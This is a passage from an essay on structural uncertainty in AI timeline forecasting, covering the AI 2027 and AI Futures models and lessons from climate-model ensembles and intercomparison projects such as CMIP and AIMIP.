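| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about five working years) |
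| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the two are so close that they would be hard to tell apart using noisy data, but after three years they differ by a factor of about 150.

The time until the singularity is T0/α, which does not depend on the starting time horizon, H0. titotal finds this absurd, since an AI with a time horizon of a nanosecond would be on course to reach an infinite one in under four years. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) replies that anyone who changes H0 should also change the initial doubling time, T0, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. A much less capable AI would also be doubling its horizon much more slowly.

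That is a fair answer, and it changes the result greatly. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before and the last takes 4.5 months, the first takes 16 years. The singularity then comes after about 163 years instead of 45 months. Both results come from the same formula, but they depend on different assumptions about which numbers change together, and the formula doesn't include those assumptions.

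### Two curves through the same data

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's time horizon data, which then had only 11 points. One was the curve above, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.39 years and an α of 8.4 percent. The other was the exponential of a quadratic, whose growth rate keeps rising but never becomes infinite. Each has three adjustable numbers, and titotal found a negligible difference in how well they fit. Yet the first gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the second gives a few months.

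In Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms, δ is close to zero for both curves over the whole period with data, so a forecaster who checked either curve against the past would find little to correct. A better estimate of α wouldn't help either, because α has meaning only if the first curve is right.

The same critique sketches six curves that someone could defend by arguing that certain data points matter more than others, though titotal endorses none of them. The dates are for two time horizons that *AI 2027*'s forecasters thought a superhuman coder might need. One forecaster had chosen a month and a half, and Lifland had chosen ten years.

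| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s curve, with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Exponential of a quadratic | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

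The choice of curve (shown down each column) matters more here than the definition of the milestone (shown across each row). The milestone matters far less on the fastest curves than on METR's, because a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date passes the thresholds at nearly the same time. A forecaster therefore has to choose a curve before judging how much the milestone matters.

The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on the group's own blog. But the group disagrees that the curves deserve similar weight, and thinks it should have given the superexponential one more than 45 percent.

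### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The group relies on conceptual arguments here and agrees with titotal that the recent speedup in the data is weak evidence. Its main argument is the one about AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length, with the added premise that such AI can be built with a finite amount of effective compute.

The argument depends on what a time horizon measures. The group takes it to measure how long tasks take people, so an AI needs only to do whatever people can do, quickly enough and at a reasonable cost, to have an infinite horizon. Some critics take it to measure intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task. An infinite horizon then sounds impossible, because some tasks will always be too hard.

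Even on the group's reading, an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer and drop below 80 percent at some enormous length. Lifland tests this by imagining human programmers sped up a hundredfold. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a 2 percent chance of completing some very long task. The sped-up programmer can try a hundred times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 87 percent. This assumes the programmer can recognise a success, which may be hard for a task that takes years. Lifland considers a finite but extremely long horizon less likely but still possible.

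The group also argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes getting better at planning and at noticing and correcting mistakes. These latter skills are useful in almost every long task, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks together. titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which depend on training data, because far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones.

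Even if both arguments hold, many different curves are consistent with them, with singularities at very different dates. Neither argument gives a value for α or a reason why α should be constant.

Lifland's own intuitions suggest that the ratio of effort between successive doublings isn't constant. He estimated the relative difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his answers would imply. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much effort as the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, and effort translated directly into time, a constant 0.93 puts the singularity 64 months away and a constant 0.7 puts it 15 months away. The group kept a single constant in its next model, with a median of 0.92, because it found no better function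 that was as simple. This is a clear example of structural uncertainty, because the doubt is about the shape of the curve.

### How far structure moves the dates

Kwa, writing for METR, reports that changing the same constant could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 when the model relies on time horizons.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with a plain exponential. With his other parameters unchanged, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date moved up to 2030. The parameter change offset most of the effect of the structural change. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a date for different reasons, and new data may then make their forecasts diverge.

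The group's move from its *AI 2027* model to the AI Futures Model is the best-documented case of a change in model structure shifting a forecast. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model's superexponential version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The table below shows AI Futures Project's rough breakdown of this five-year difference. The last column sorts the changes by the kinds of uncertainty defined above.

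| Change | Delay | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year | Parameters |
| Less speedup from AI before it reaches the milestone | 2 years | Mostly structure |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year | Inputs |
| Counting computation for experiments as well as labour | 1 year | Structure |

Structural changes account for about three of the five years. New evidence accounts for much less. Time horizons at 80 percent success grew more slowly than the old parameters implied, which accounts for 0.6 years. The split is approximate because the changes interact, and applying them in a different order might give different shares.

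Part of the two-year item was a bug. O'Hagan groups programming errors with wrong science because both make a model's output wrong even when its inputs are right. In practice they are worth separating, since someone who reads the code can find a bug.

A more worrying part of that item is that the old model did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research. In that model, if AI doubled research effort and kept it there, software progress would run twice as fast forever. The builders say they hadn't realised they were assuming this. The old model had no parameter for diminishing returns, so Monte Carlo runs could not vary them.

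### Opposite answers from 27 data points

Estimating a parameter from data requires a model, so better data alone may not remove structural uncertainty. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computation in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

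They estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is related to the CES function's ρ by σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). Labour and computation are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.15 corresponds to a σ of 0.87.

Their method relies on prices. If computation gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more computation per employee. Whitfill and Wu measure how strongly the companies responded, in two ways:

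- **Raw computation.** The inputs are labour and the total computation used for research. This gives σ = 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes.
- **Frontier experiments.** The inputs are labour and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gives σ = −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which labour without more experiments achieves nothing.

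The answers differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew even faster, so the price of a frontier experiment rose.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the plausibility of a software intelligence explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is above 1, AI that can replace researchers sets off an explosion as long as the returns to research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it is below 1, an explosion requires software to become easier to improve as it gets better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

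Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. If raw computation were the right input, as the first estimate assumes, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the result, but the result changes completely.

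One of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks gives a qualitatively different result, although they describe all the results as similar. When they calculate the price of computation differently, the raw-computation estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. This is below the critical threshold of 1, but too close to it to be sure that the true value is too. The data don't show whether computation will be a bottleneck, and more observations of the same kind would not show which input to count.

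A recent model shows how the choice of structure can also hide such a question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives two conditions for an explosion. AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, and it must get efficient quickly enough at the tasks it can already do. Both hold in 49 percent of Monte Carlo draws. Tadepalli calculates that learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, and learning the exact elasticity of substitution would remove only 2 percent.

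Substitution could matter more than Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis suggests. The elasticity in Tadepalli's model describes substitution between research tasks, and its range stays below 1. The model covers only the computation that runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli says that it leaves out bottlenecks from computation for experiments, which are the issue in Whitfill and Wu's paper. A sensitivity analysis ranks the parameters within one structure, so it can give no weight to a mechanism outside that structure. Tadepalli also warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion.

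### When a structure becomes a parameter

The *AI 2027* model selected one of its curves at random, with a fixed probability for each. The choice of curve looks like a parameter because a programmer would store it as one more number.

Cael et al. do the same thing deliberately for the climate. They take a simple equation for global temperature and add a switch with six settings. One leaves the equation linear, and the others each add a different nonlinearity or a slow feedback. All six start out equally likely, and their fit to temperatures from 1850 to 2020 then changes the probabilities. The most probable version, in which the strength of the climate's feedback depends on temperature, ends up with a probability of 45 percent. For warming by 2100 on one emissions pathway, the range across all six versions is about three times as wide as the range within that version alone, so a modeller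 who picked it and varied only its parameters would have missed most of the uncertainty.

So a switch is a parameter in the mathematics, but it captures structural uncertainty, limited to the structures on the list. Adding a structure to the list moves it from the unknown δ into the part of the model that a Monte Carlo simulation can explore. Sometimes a switch isn't necessary. The superexponential curve becomes a plain exponential as α approaches zero, so a range for α that includes zero covers both. But no value of α produces titotal's exponential of a quadratic.

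The list can also mislead when it doesn't include the correct model. In the version that Cael et al. found most probable, the climate becomes less sensitive as it warms, whereas detailed climate models typically show the opposite. Cael et al. think the likely cause is a recent geographical pattern in the warming, which their one-equation model can't represent. The data favoured the version that best imitated this missing process. Since the pattern probably won't last, that version may underestimate future warming.

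AI forecasters who add switches will probably have the same problem, with less data to correct it. Cael et al. had 170 years of temperature data. When two curves fit 11 time horizons equally well, the data barely change the probabilities the forecaster first assigned to each curve.

### Can small structural errors ruin a forecast?

Some philosophers of science think the problem goes deeper than missing options. In a nonlinear system, tiny errors in the starting conditions can grow until they make the forecast unreliable, which is known as the butterfly effect. A forecaster with perfect equations can cope with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities. *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this remedy fails if the equations are even slightly wrong. The probabilities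 then describe the model's behaviour, which may differ greatly from the real system's, and they can mislead anyone who acts on them. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting* (Bradley, Frigg and colleagues) uses a simple example to show that varying the starting conditions does not address structural error.

They call this the hawkmoth effect. If it is common, it threatens a great deal of climate science. The philosopher Eric Winsberg disputes that it is common in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*. He treats the case for it as an argument by analogy, from models known to behave badly to a much broader range of models, and argues that many predictive models differ in ways that weaken the analogy. Winsberg and various co-authors have since argued that the mathematics behind the effect doesn't support the conclusion either. The effect's proponents replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*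 (2022), which rejects the criticisms and states the claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, meaning that a small change to the equations can change the behaviour completely, then structural error limits its probability forecasts in principle.

The claim is easier to accept when stated that way, and it leaves open which models meet the condition. The AI models here mostly don't seem to, since their growth curves are smooth, not chaotic, and small changes usually have small effects. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.09, for example, moves the singularity from 45 months to 50. The singularity vanishes at α = 0, but even there the forecast doesn't change suddenly, because for very small α the singularity is already decades away.

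Structural errors in AI forecasting are a more ordinary problem because they are large. For 2030, one curve gives a time horizon of a few months, and another that fits the same data gives an infinite one. That difference is enough reason to doubt a probability for 2030, without a theorem about tiny errors. Forecasts for the next year should be more reliable, since different curves have had less time to separate. But even short-range forecasts can fail, as the unexpected 1.7x speedup at Anthropic showed.

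## What the spread of a set of models measures

When several curves fit the same data, a forecaster can run all of them and see how far apart the results are. Climate scientists do this routinely and call the set of results an ensemble. What the spread of an ensemble measures depends on what the modellers varied.

In *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues describe the main kinds of ensemble. An initial-condition ensemble consists of runs of one model from slightly different starting states, so its spread measures the effect of chance. A perturbed-parameter ensemble consists of runs of one model with different parameter values. A multi-model ensemble combines models with different equations. Its spread includes structural uncertainty and the effects of any other differences between the models, such as their parameter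 values. AI forecasters have had little need for initial-condition ensembles, because their models mostly leave chance out.

### One climate model run thousands of times

Climateprediction.net produced the classic perturbed-parameter ensemble by running a climate model on volunteers' home computers. More than 90,000 people in over 140 countries had signed up by the time *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005) reported the first results. Each computer received one version of a model from the UK's Met Office and simulated 45 years: 15 to calibrate a simplified ocean, 15 as a control, and 15 with doubled carbon dioxide.

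Stainforth and colleagues analysed 2,578 simulations. They varied six parameters that affect clouds and rain, such as the speed at which ice falls, giving each two or three values that experts considered plausible. They also ran many combinations from several starting conditions. After they removed unstable runs, 414 distinct versions of the model remained.

Climate sensitivity in these versions ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 °C, a range more than twice as wide as the one across the different models in the IPCC's 2001 report. Most versions were near 3.4 °C, the value for the original model, but 4.2 percent were above 8 °C. Observations didn't rule out the extreme versions, because every version matched the present climate about as well as other leading models did.

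Stainforth and colleagues decline to treat the 4.2 percent as a probability, because it depends on which parameters they varied and by how much, and they call those choices relatively arbitrary. When they left out all changes to the parameter that controls how much surrounding air mixes into rising air, no version was above 8 °C. When they instead left out changes to the threshold at which cloud turns to rain, the share above 8 °C rose to 4.9 percent.

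Changing one parameter at a time and adding up the effects would have saved effort, but it systematically underestimated the sensitivity of versions with several changes. It would therefore have made high warming look less likely than it was in the full ensemble.

Other groups have built ensembles like this from other models. Sensitivity runs from about 4 to 10 °C in one using the Japanese model MIROC, and from about 2 to 3 °C in one using the American model CAM. Someone with only one of these ensembles would have had hundreds of model years to study, but a range that excluded every result in the other.

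### Monte Carlo runs of an AI model

The Monte Carlo distributions that AI forecasters publish are perturbed-parameter ensembles too. Each run of Kwa's model draws new parameter values and puts them into the same two equations. In the sensitivity analysis in METR's note, the date of 99 percent automation depends most on β, which sets how quickly software gets harder to improve, and on 1/v, which sets how slowly automation rises with effective compute. The other parameters have modest effects. Like Tadepalli's, this analysis can't rank the effects of factors that its equations leave out, such as research taste.

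Climate scientists describe the same limit. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues note in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2009) that even ensembles with tens of thousands of members are "always structurally constrained to a single model". Tebaldi and Knutti argue in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (2007) that widening the parameter ranges doesn't solve this.

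Switching between whole formulas, as the *AI 2027* model did with its growth curves, covers a little more. The AI Futures Model similarly has three ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident, which seems fair for the part of the model they varied. But all three versions use the same equations for research taste and for combining labour with computation, so their similar dates are not evidence that those equations are right.

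The 1.7x speedup at Anthropic had a forecast probability of less than 4 percent, which is weak evidence that the published distributions are too narrow. Outcomes this unlikely would occur about one time in 25 even with a good forecast, but we would expect them more often if the spread reflected little besides uncertainty about parameters.

### Models that happen to exist

Modellers could try to address structural uncertainty by using a multi-model ensemble. The largest in climate science comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which makes available more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. Nobody chose these models to represent the range of reasonable ways to build a climate model. Tebaldi and Knutti call such a collection an *ensemble of opportunity* because the organisers ask for results from anyone willing to contribute, and who contributes depends on interest,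 funding and computers.

The spread of a set of climate models can understate the uncertainty for at least two reasons. Most groups submit only their best model, so the ensemble is a collection of best guesses. And once a group has tuned its model to fit the observations, it rarely looks for another version that fits equally well but predicts something different. When Tebaldi and Knutti wrote, the main climate models had sensitivities of about 2.0 to 4.5 °C, while several studies using simpler models or perturbed parameters found a substantial probability of values above 4.5 °C. They concluded that the multi-model range was probably a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

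The range can also change when nobody has learned anything, because different groups take part in the next round. AI forecasting has so few models that this effect could be large. The median dates for Cotra's model, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* are 2050, 2045 and 2034. Their average is 2043, but an analyst who dropped Cotra's model as out of date would get the middle of 2039. (The three milestones aren't quite the same, which is another reason not to take either average seriously.)

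Selection probably also affects who builds models of AI takeoff and timelines. Someone who expects AI to change the world within ten years has much more reason to spend months on a detailed model of how than someone who expects progress to level off, who may just say so in an essay. If so, slow scenarios will be less common among the models than among the views of informed people, and combining the models will not correct for this.

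### Does the truth lie near the average?

Suppose twenty models give twenty dates. One interpretation is that each date is the true date plus an independent random error. If so, the errors cancel as more models are added, and the average approaches the true date.

Alternatively, the truth may be *exchangeable* with the models, meaning it behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced them. It could then fall anywhere in the spread, and adding models would only give a better estimate of the spread's width.

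If the models' errors are independent, with standard deviation σ, the average of n models has a typical error of σ/√n. If the truth is exchangeable with models whose standard deviation is σ, a single model has a typical error of √2 × σ, because both the model and the truth vary. The average of n models then has a typical error of σ × √(1 + 1/n), which never falls below σ. The table gives the typical error of the average as a percentage of the typical error of one model.

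| Number of models | Truth plus independent error | Truth exchangeable with the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% |
| 22 | 21% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 71% |

Suppose AI forecasting models give dates with a standard deviation of three years. If their errors were independent, averaging 300 such models would give the date to within about two months. This is hard to believe, because adding more models doesn't supply the right equations if no group knows them. On the exchangeable reading, the uncertainty stays at about three years.

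Climate scientists can check which reading fits because they have observations from thousands of places. Knutti and colleagues averaged 22 models' simulations of present-day temperature. The average still had more than half the error of a typical model, two to three times what it would have had if the models' errors were independent. This result is closer to the exchangeable column, although shared code or theory would also leave an error that averaging can't remove. *Understanding the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles* reports that the exchangeable reading is the better assumption for the next generation of models, except for large-scale averages.

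Another check is to rank the observed value among the models' values at each place on the map. If reality is like another model, every rank should come up equally often. *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble* (2010) explains this as a test of whether events given a probability of p percent happen p percent of the time, and finds that ranges that treat reality as exchangeable with the models do much better than ranges centred on the models' average. Later comparisons found that multi-model ensembles tend to be somewhat too wide on this test, while ensembles from a single model tend to be too narrow. This is a reason to expect Monte Carlo runs from a single AI model to be too narrow as well.

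The choice of reading can change a forecast a lot. Tebaldi and Knutti compare two ways of using one set of climate models to estimate summer warming in western North America by the end of this century. Counting the models gives a 19 percent chance of more than 5 °C. Giving extra weight to models near the consensus, which makes sense if the models scatter around the truth, gives a 1 percent chance. Tebaldi points out in a later comparison that methods that share a reading can still produce distributions with different widths and centres, depending on their assumptions.

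For AI, the exchangeable reading is the better default, but it can still understate the uncertainty. It assumes that reality resembles some model these groups might have built. If every group leaves out the same bottleneck, the truth can lie outside all of their results.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

In 2009 the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton proposed a simple way to work out how much of the uncertainty in temperature projections comes from each of three sources. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's projection and used the wiggles around the curve to measure internal variability, the climate's natural ups and downs. They measured model uncertainty by the variance between different models' curves under the same emissions. They measured scenario uncertainty by the variance between the averages for different emissions pathways, and added the three to get the total.

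The main source of uncertainty in a forecast of global temperature depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. Internal variability matters most in the first few years, differences between models over the next few decades, and emissions late in the century.

An AI version would need a fourth term for parameters, which Hawkins and Sutton didn't separate out because each of their models had one set of parameter values. Most published AI distributions include only this term. They are based on one set of equations, one assumption about policy and no random events, so the other three terms are zero by construction, however large they are in reality.

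The *law of total variance* makes it possible to add the structural term. If T is the date of a milestone and M is the model, then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | M)] + Var(E[T | M])

The first term on the right is the average variance within the models. The second is the variance between their mean dates.

As an illustration, suppose three models have mean dates of 2028, 2031 and 2034, each with a standard deviation of two years. With equal weights, the variance within the models is 2² = 4. The means differ from their average by −3, 0 and 3 years, so the variance between the models is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The total variance is 10, of which 60 percent is structural. The overall standard deviation is therefore 3.2 years, and relying on the middle model alone would understate it by more than a third.

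The 60 percent figure is much less precise than it looks. It is calculated as if the three models were the only possible ones. If they are a sample from a larger population, the usual estimate divides by 2 instead of 3, which gives a between-model variance of 9 and a structural share of 69 percent. Three models are also too few to estimate that variance well. Even if they were random draws from a normal distribution, a 95 percent confidence interval for the between-model variance would run from 2.4 to about 360, and the structural share from 38 to 99 percent.

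This term can also include differences that aren't structural. Two models of AI timelines can give different mean dates because their builders assumed different chip supplies, defined the milestone differently or guessed different parameter values. Unless the modellers run them with the same inputs and milestone, the calculation counts all of those differences as structural.

Running each model too few times causes a separate problem, because chance differences between the models' averages look like disagreement between the models. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, which studies climate models with only a handful of runs each. The problem hardly matters for AI timeline models, because researchers can run them thousands of times.

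Landsberg and colleagues' main result is more relevant. They compared five conventional climate models with five AI emulators, neural networks that learn to reproduce the climate from past data. For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between models was 2.18 squared degrees for the conventional models and 0.73 for the emulators. The emulators had all learned from the same historical dataset, which is presumably why they agreed so closely on it. When the researchers raised the sea surface temperature by 2 °C, the variance between the emulators roughly doubled, to 1.42, although that estimate is uncertain. AI forecasters also fit their models to much the same few trends, so close agreement about next year is little reassurance about what will happen after AI takes over AI research.

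### Dates that may never arrive

Variance is a poor measure of spread for many AI forecasts because some runs never reach the milestone. Strictly, the mean date is then infinite and the variance is undefined. In practice a simulation stops at some year, and if the modeller records that year for the unfinished runs, the variance depends on when the simulation stopped.

Suppose that 90 percent of a model's runs reach the milestone, at dates with a mean of 2031 and a standard deviation of two years, and the other 10 percent never do and are assigned the date the simulation ends. If the simulation ends in 2050, the mean is late 2032 and the standard deviation is six years. If it ends in 2100, the mean is late 2037 and the standard deviation is 21 years. The median is spring 2031 in both cases, and it would stay finite as long as more than half the runs reached the milestone.

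The mean can mislead even when every run finishes. Cal-Adapt's *Model Uncertainty* (2026), a guide for planners in California, shows projections of the state's warming in which most models give 3 to 5 °C and a few give 7 to 8 °C. The average, about 4.7 °C, is near the top of the larger group and far below the smaller one. Takeoff forecasts could easily split in the same way, and the average duration would then describe neither the runs that reach superintelligence after a few months nor those delayed for a long time by the need for more chips.

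Probabilities by year avoid both problems, since a run in which the event never happens counts as a "no" for every year. They are also easy to combine, because the probability across several models is the weighted average of the probabilities from each. The table shows this calculation for the same three illustrative models, assuming each has a normal distribution.

| | By the start of 2030 | By the start of 2035 |
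| --- | --- | --- |
| Model centred on 2028 | 84% | Over 99% |
| Model centred on 2031 | 31% | 98% |
| Model centred on 2034 | 2% | 69% |
| Equal-weight average | 39% | 89% |
| Structural share of the variance | 48% | 20% |

The last row again uses the law of total variance, this time for a yes-or-no event, whose variance of p × (1 − p) is always finite. For 2030, the total variance is 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.238 and the average within the models is 0.123, which leaves 0.115, or 48 percent, between them. This structural share is much lower for 2035 because all three models give the milestone a high probability by then. A forecaster should therefore report the share for the year that matters to the decision, and show each model's probability next to the average. Different research is needed when the models give 84, 31 and 2 percent than when all three give 39 percent.

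### When the number of runs becomes a weight

All of these calculations weighted each model equally. Someone who pools every available run instead weights each model by the number of runs it supplied, often without noticing.

The IPCC's collection of emission scenarios has this problem. The scenarios come from models of the economy and energy system and describe how emissions might change under different policies. Nappo explains in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that the IPCC working group on mitigation accepts any scenario that passes minimal vetting, which requires it to cover key indicators and be consistent with past observations. One model can supply any number of scenarios. The median of the whole collection therefore depends partly on which teams had the time and money to submit the most, and the number of scenarios that use a technology doesn't measure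 how likely that technology is.

Nappo traces this practice of accepting every scenario to the IPCC's mandate to be neutral about policy, because it spares the authors from choosing whose scenarios deserve attention. That is a reasonable motive for a body that answers to governments, but Nappo finds that the resulting collection doesn't represent the relevant range of uncertainty well. One proposed reform is a structured ensemble, in which the organisers design the set of scenarios.

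Uneven participation can distort the spread as well as the average. In the climate model collection that Knutti and colleagues studied, the range of warming in 2100 looked wider for two lower-emission pathways than for a high-emission one, although uncertainty should grow with warming. This was because fewer models had run the high-emission pathway. Among the models that had run all three, the ranges for the lower pathways were much narrower.

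The same thing can easily happen with AI models. In the three-model example, suppose that the model centred on 2028 supplies 10,000 runs and the other two supply 1,000 each. Pooling the runs moves the mean from 2031 to late 2028 and cuts the structural share of the variance from 60 to 44 percent, so the models appear to disagree less. Both changes result only from the unequal numbers of runs.

Setting each model's total weight first, then dividing it equally among that model's runs, corrects for unequal numbers of runs, but it doesn't settle what counts as one model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each publish forecasts from the AI Futures Model with their own parameters. A collection that weighted those three forecasts and Kwa's equally would give one set of equations three quarters of the total weight.

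## Running different models on the same experiments

Climate scientists use a *model intercomparison* to separate structural differences between models from differences in inputs and definitions. Several groups run the same prescribed experiments and report the same outputs. *AMIP* (Gates, 1992) distinguishes two levels of comparison. At level 1, someone collects runs the groups have already made, and at level 2, the groups make new runs for the comparison. Averaging the published median dates of Cotra's model, the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* is a level 1 comparison, and it cannot show why the dates differ.

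### From one experiment to CMIP7

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began in 1989. Every group simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 1988, using the observed sea temperatures and sea ice for each month and the same values for carbon dioxide and sunlight. Because the ocean conditions were observed rather than simulated, any error had to come from a model's atmosphere or land. Groups reported a standard list of monthly averages, which a US national laboratory stored in a common format. The rules were otherwise loose, and each group could treat the land surface as it liked.

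By 1995, 31 groups, nearly the whole field, had taken part in the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project. *An Overview of the Results of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP)* (Gates, Boyle and colleagues, 1998) reports that the average of the models matched the observed large-scale pattern of temperature and pressure fairly well but simulated clouds poorly. No model was best in all respects. Some groups later repeated the experiment with revised models, which had much smaller errors for clouds but only slightly smaller ones for most other variables.

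CMIP extended this approach to models that also simulate the ocean. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) explains why CMIP's organisers want every group to use the same inputs for the historical run. If groups chose their own, the results would better reflect how uncertain the inputs are, but nobody could tell how much of the spread in results came from the models. The organisers therefore prescribe one best estimate of the inputs and explore alternatives in separate runs.

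The project's success put a heavy burden on modelling centres. The sixth phase included 21 specialised projects with about 190 proposed experiments, or 40,000 simulated years. The organisers acknowledge in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) that the centres carry this burden while much of the credit goes to the people who analyse the results. In the seventh phase, only a small set of experiments, known as the DECK, is compulsory. An open archive lets researchers study the results without running a climate model themselves.

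### Why unrealistic experiments are useful

Two of the compulsory experiments use scenarios that nobody expects to happen. In one, carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples and then stays constant. In the other, it rises by 1 percent a year.

Realistic runs combine many causes, so errors can cancel. Suppose one model gives 1.6 °C of past warming from greenhouse gases and 0.5 °C of cooling from air pollution, and another gives 2.4 °C and 1.3 °C. Both match an observed warming of 1.1 °C. But their predictions of how much warming will follow if countries clean up their air differ by 0.8 °C, which the historical run alone doesn't show.

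Quadrupling carbon dioxide in one step removes most of these complications. The planet at first absorbs more energy than it emits, and the imbalance shrinks as it warms. To a good approximation,

N = F − λT

where N is the imbalance, F is the initial push from the extra carbon dioxide (the *forcing*), T is the warming so far and λ is the strength of the feedbacks that restore balance. If a researcher plots N against T, the points fall near a straight line. Its starting height gives F and its slope gives λ. Warming stops at F/λ.

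Suppose one model has F = 7 watts per square metre and λ = 1, and another has F = 8.4 and λ = 1.2. Both eventually warm by 7 °C, or about 3.5 °C per doubling, so they have the same climate sensitivity. The plot shows that they reach it with different values of F and λ. The 1 percent run adds information about timing. Carbon dioxide doubles after 70 years, when warming is still below its long-run value because the ocean is still absorbing heat.

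Eyring and colleagues write that earlier phases of CMIP did not measure forcing precisely enough, which made it hard to explain why models responded differently. CMIP7 therefore adds three short required runs that hold sea temperatures fixed to measure the forcing directly.

### A young field sets up its own comparison

Modellers who use neural networks to simulate the climate recently set up a project of this kind. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol and the first results, from eight models built by six groups. Two of the organisers proposed the project in late 2024. It reuses the AMIP design and CMIP's output format so that existing analysis software would work with little change.

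Each group had to train its model on one dataset covering 1979 to 2014, then simulate 1979 to 2024, which left ten years for testing. Groups also had to run their models five times to show natural variability. They were then asked to repeat the simulation with the sea 2 °C warmer everywhere, and again with it 4 °C warmer, conditions far outside the training data.

The models' performance over the historical period was a poor guide to their performance under new conditions. Most had smaller historical errors than the conventional climate model used for comparison, though that model had not been tuned to the same dataset. In the runs with warmer seas, two behaved much like the conventional model, with extra warming over land, but three implausibly predicted that the land would cool.

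The organisers banned carbon dioxide as an input because it rose so steadily during the training period that a neural network could infer the date from it and learn when particular events happened. Computation, staff and software have likewise grown together at AI companies, so a forecasting model fitted to those years can easily attribute the effect of one to another.

Under the ban, one model failed to reproduce the observed warming trend, although a similar version that included carbon dioxide had succeeded. Henn and colleagues think the ban probably explains the difference. A common rule can therefore make a model look worse than it is, which is a good reason to let teams submit an unrestricted run as well.

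*Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) proposes two minimum requirements for such models. Users must be able to vary each outside influence independently, and developers must test the models under conditions unlike the past. An extrapolation of METR's time horizon trend fails the first requirement. Its only input is the date, so it cannot predict what would happen if companies stopped buying chips.

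### Lessons from energy and climate economics

Models of energy and the economy are a closer precedent for AI forecasting than climate models are, because their builders, like AI forecasters, have to choose equations for how people and companies behave.

The Energy Modeling Forum, founded at Stanford University in 1976, brings modellers and users together to run common scenarios. Its first study asked how much an energy shortage would harm the US economy. The models disagreed, and the group traced much of the disagreement to the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. William Hogan and Alan Manne explained the result in a 1977 essay, *Energy-Economy Interactions: The Fable of the Elephant and the Rabbit?*

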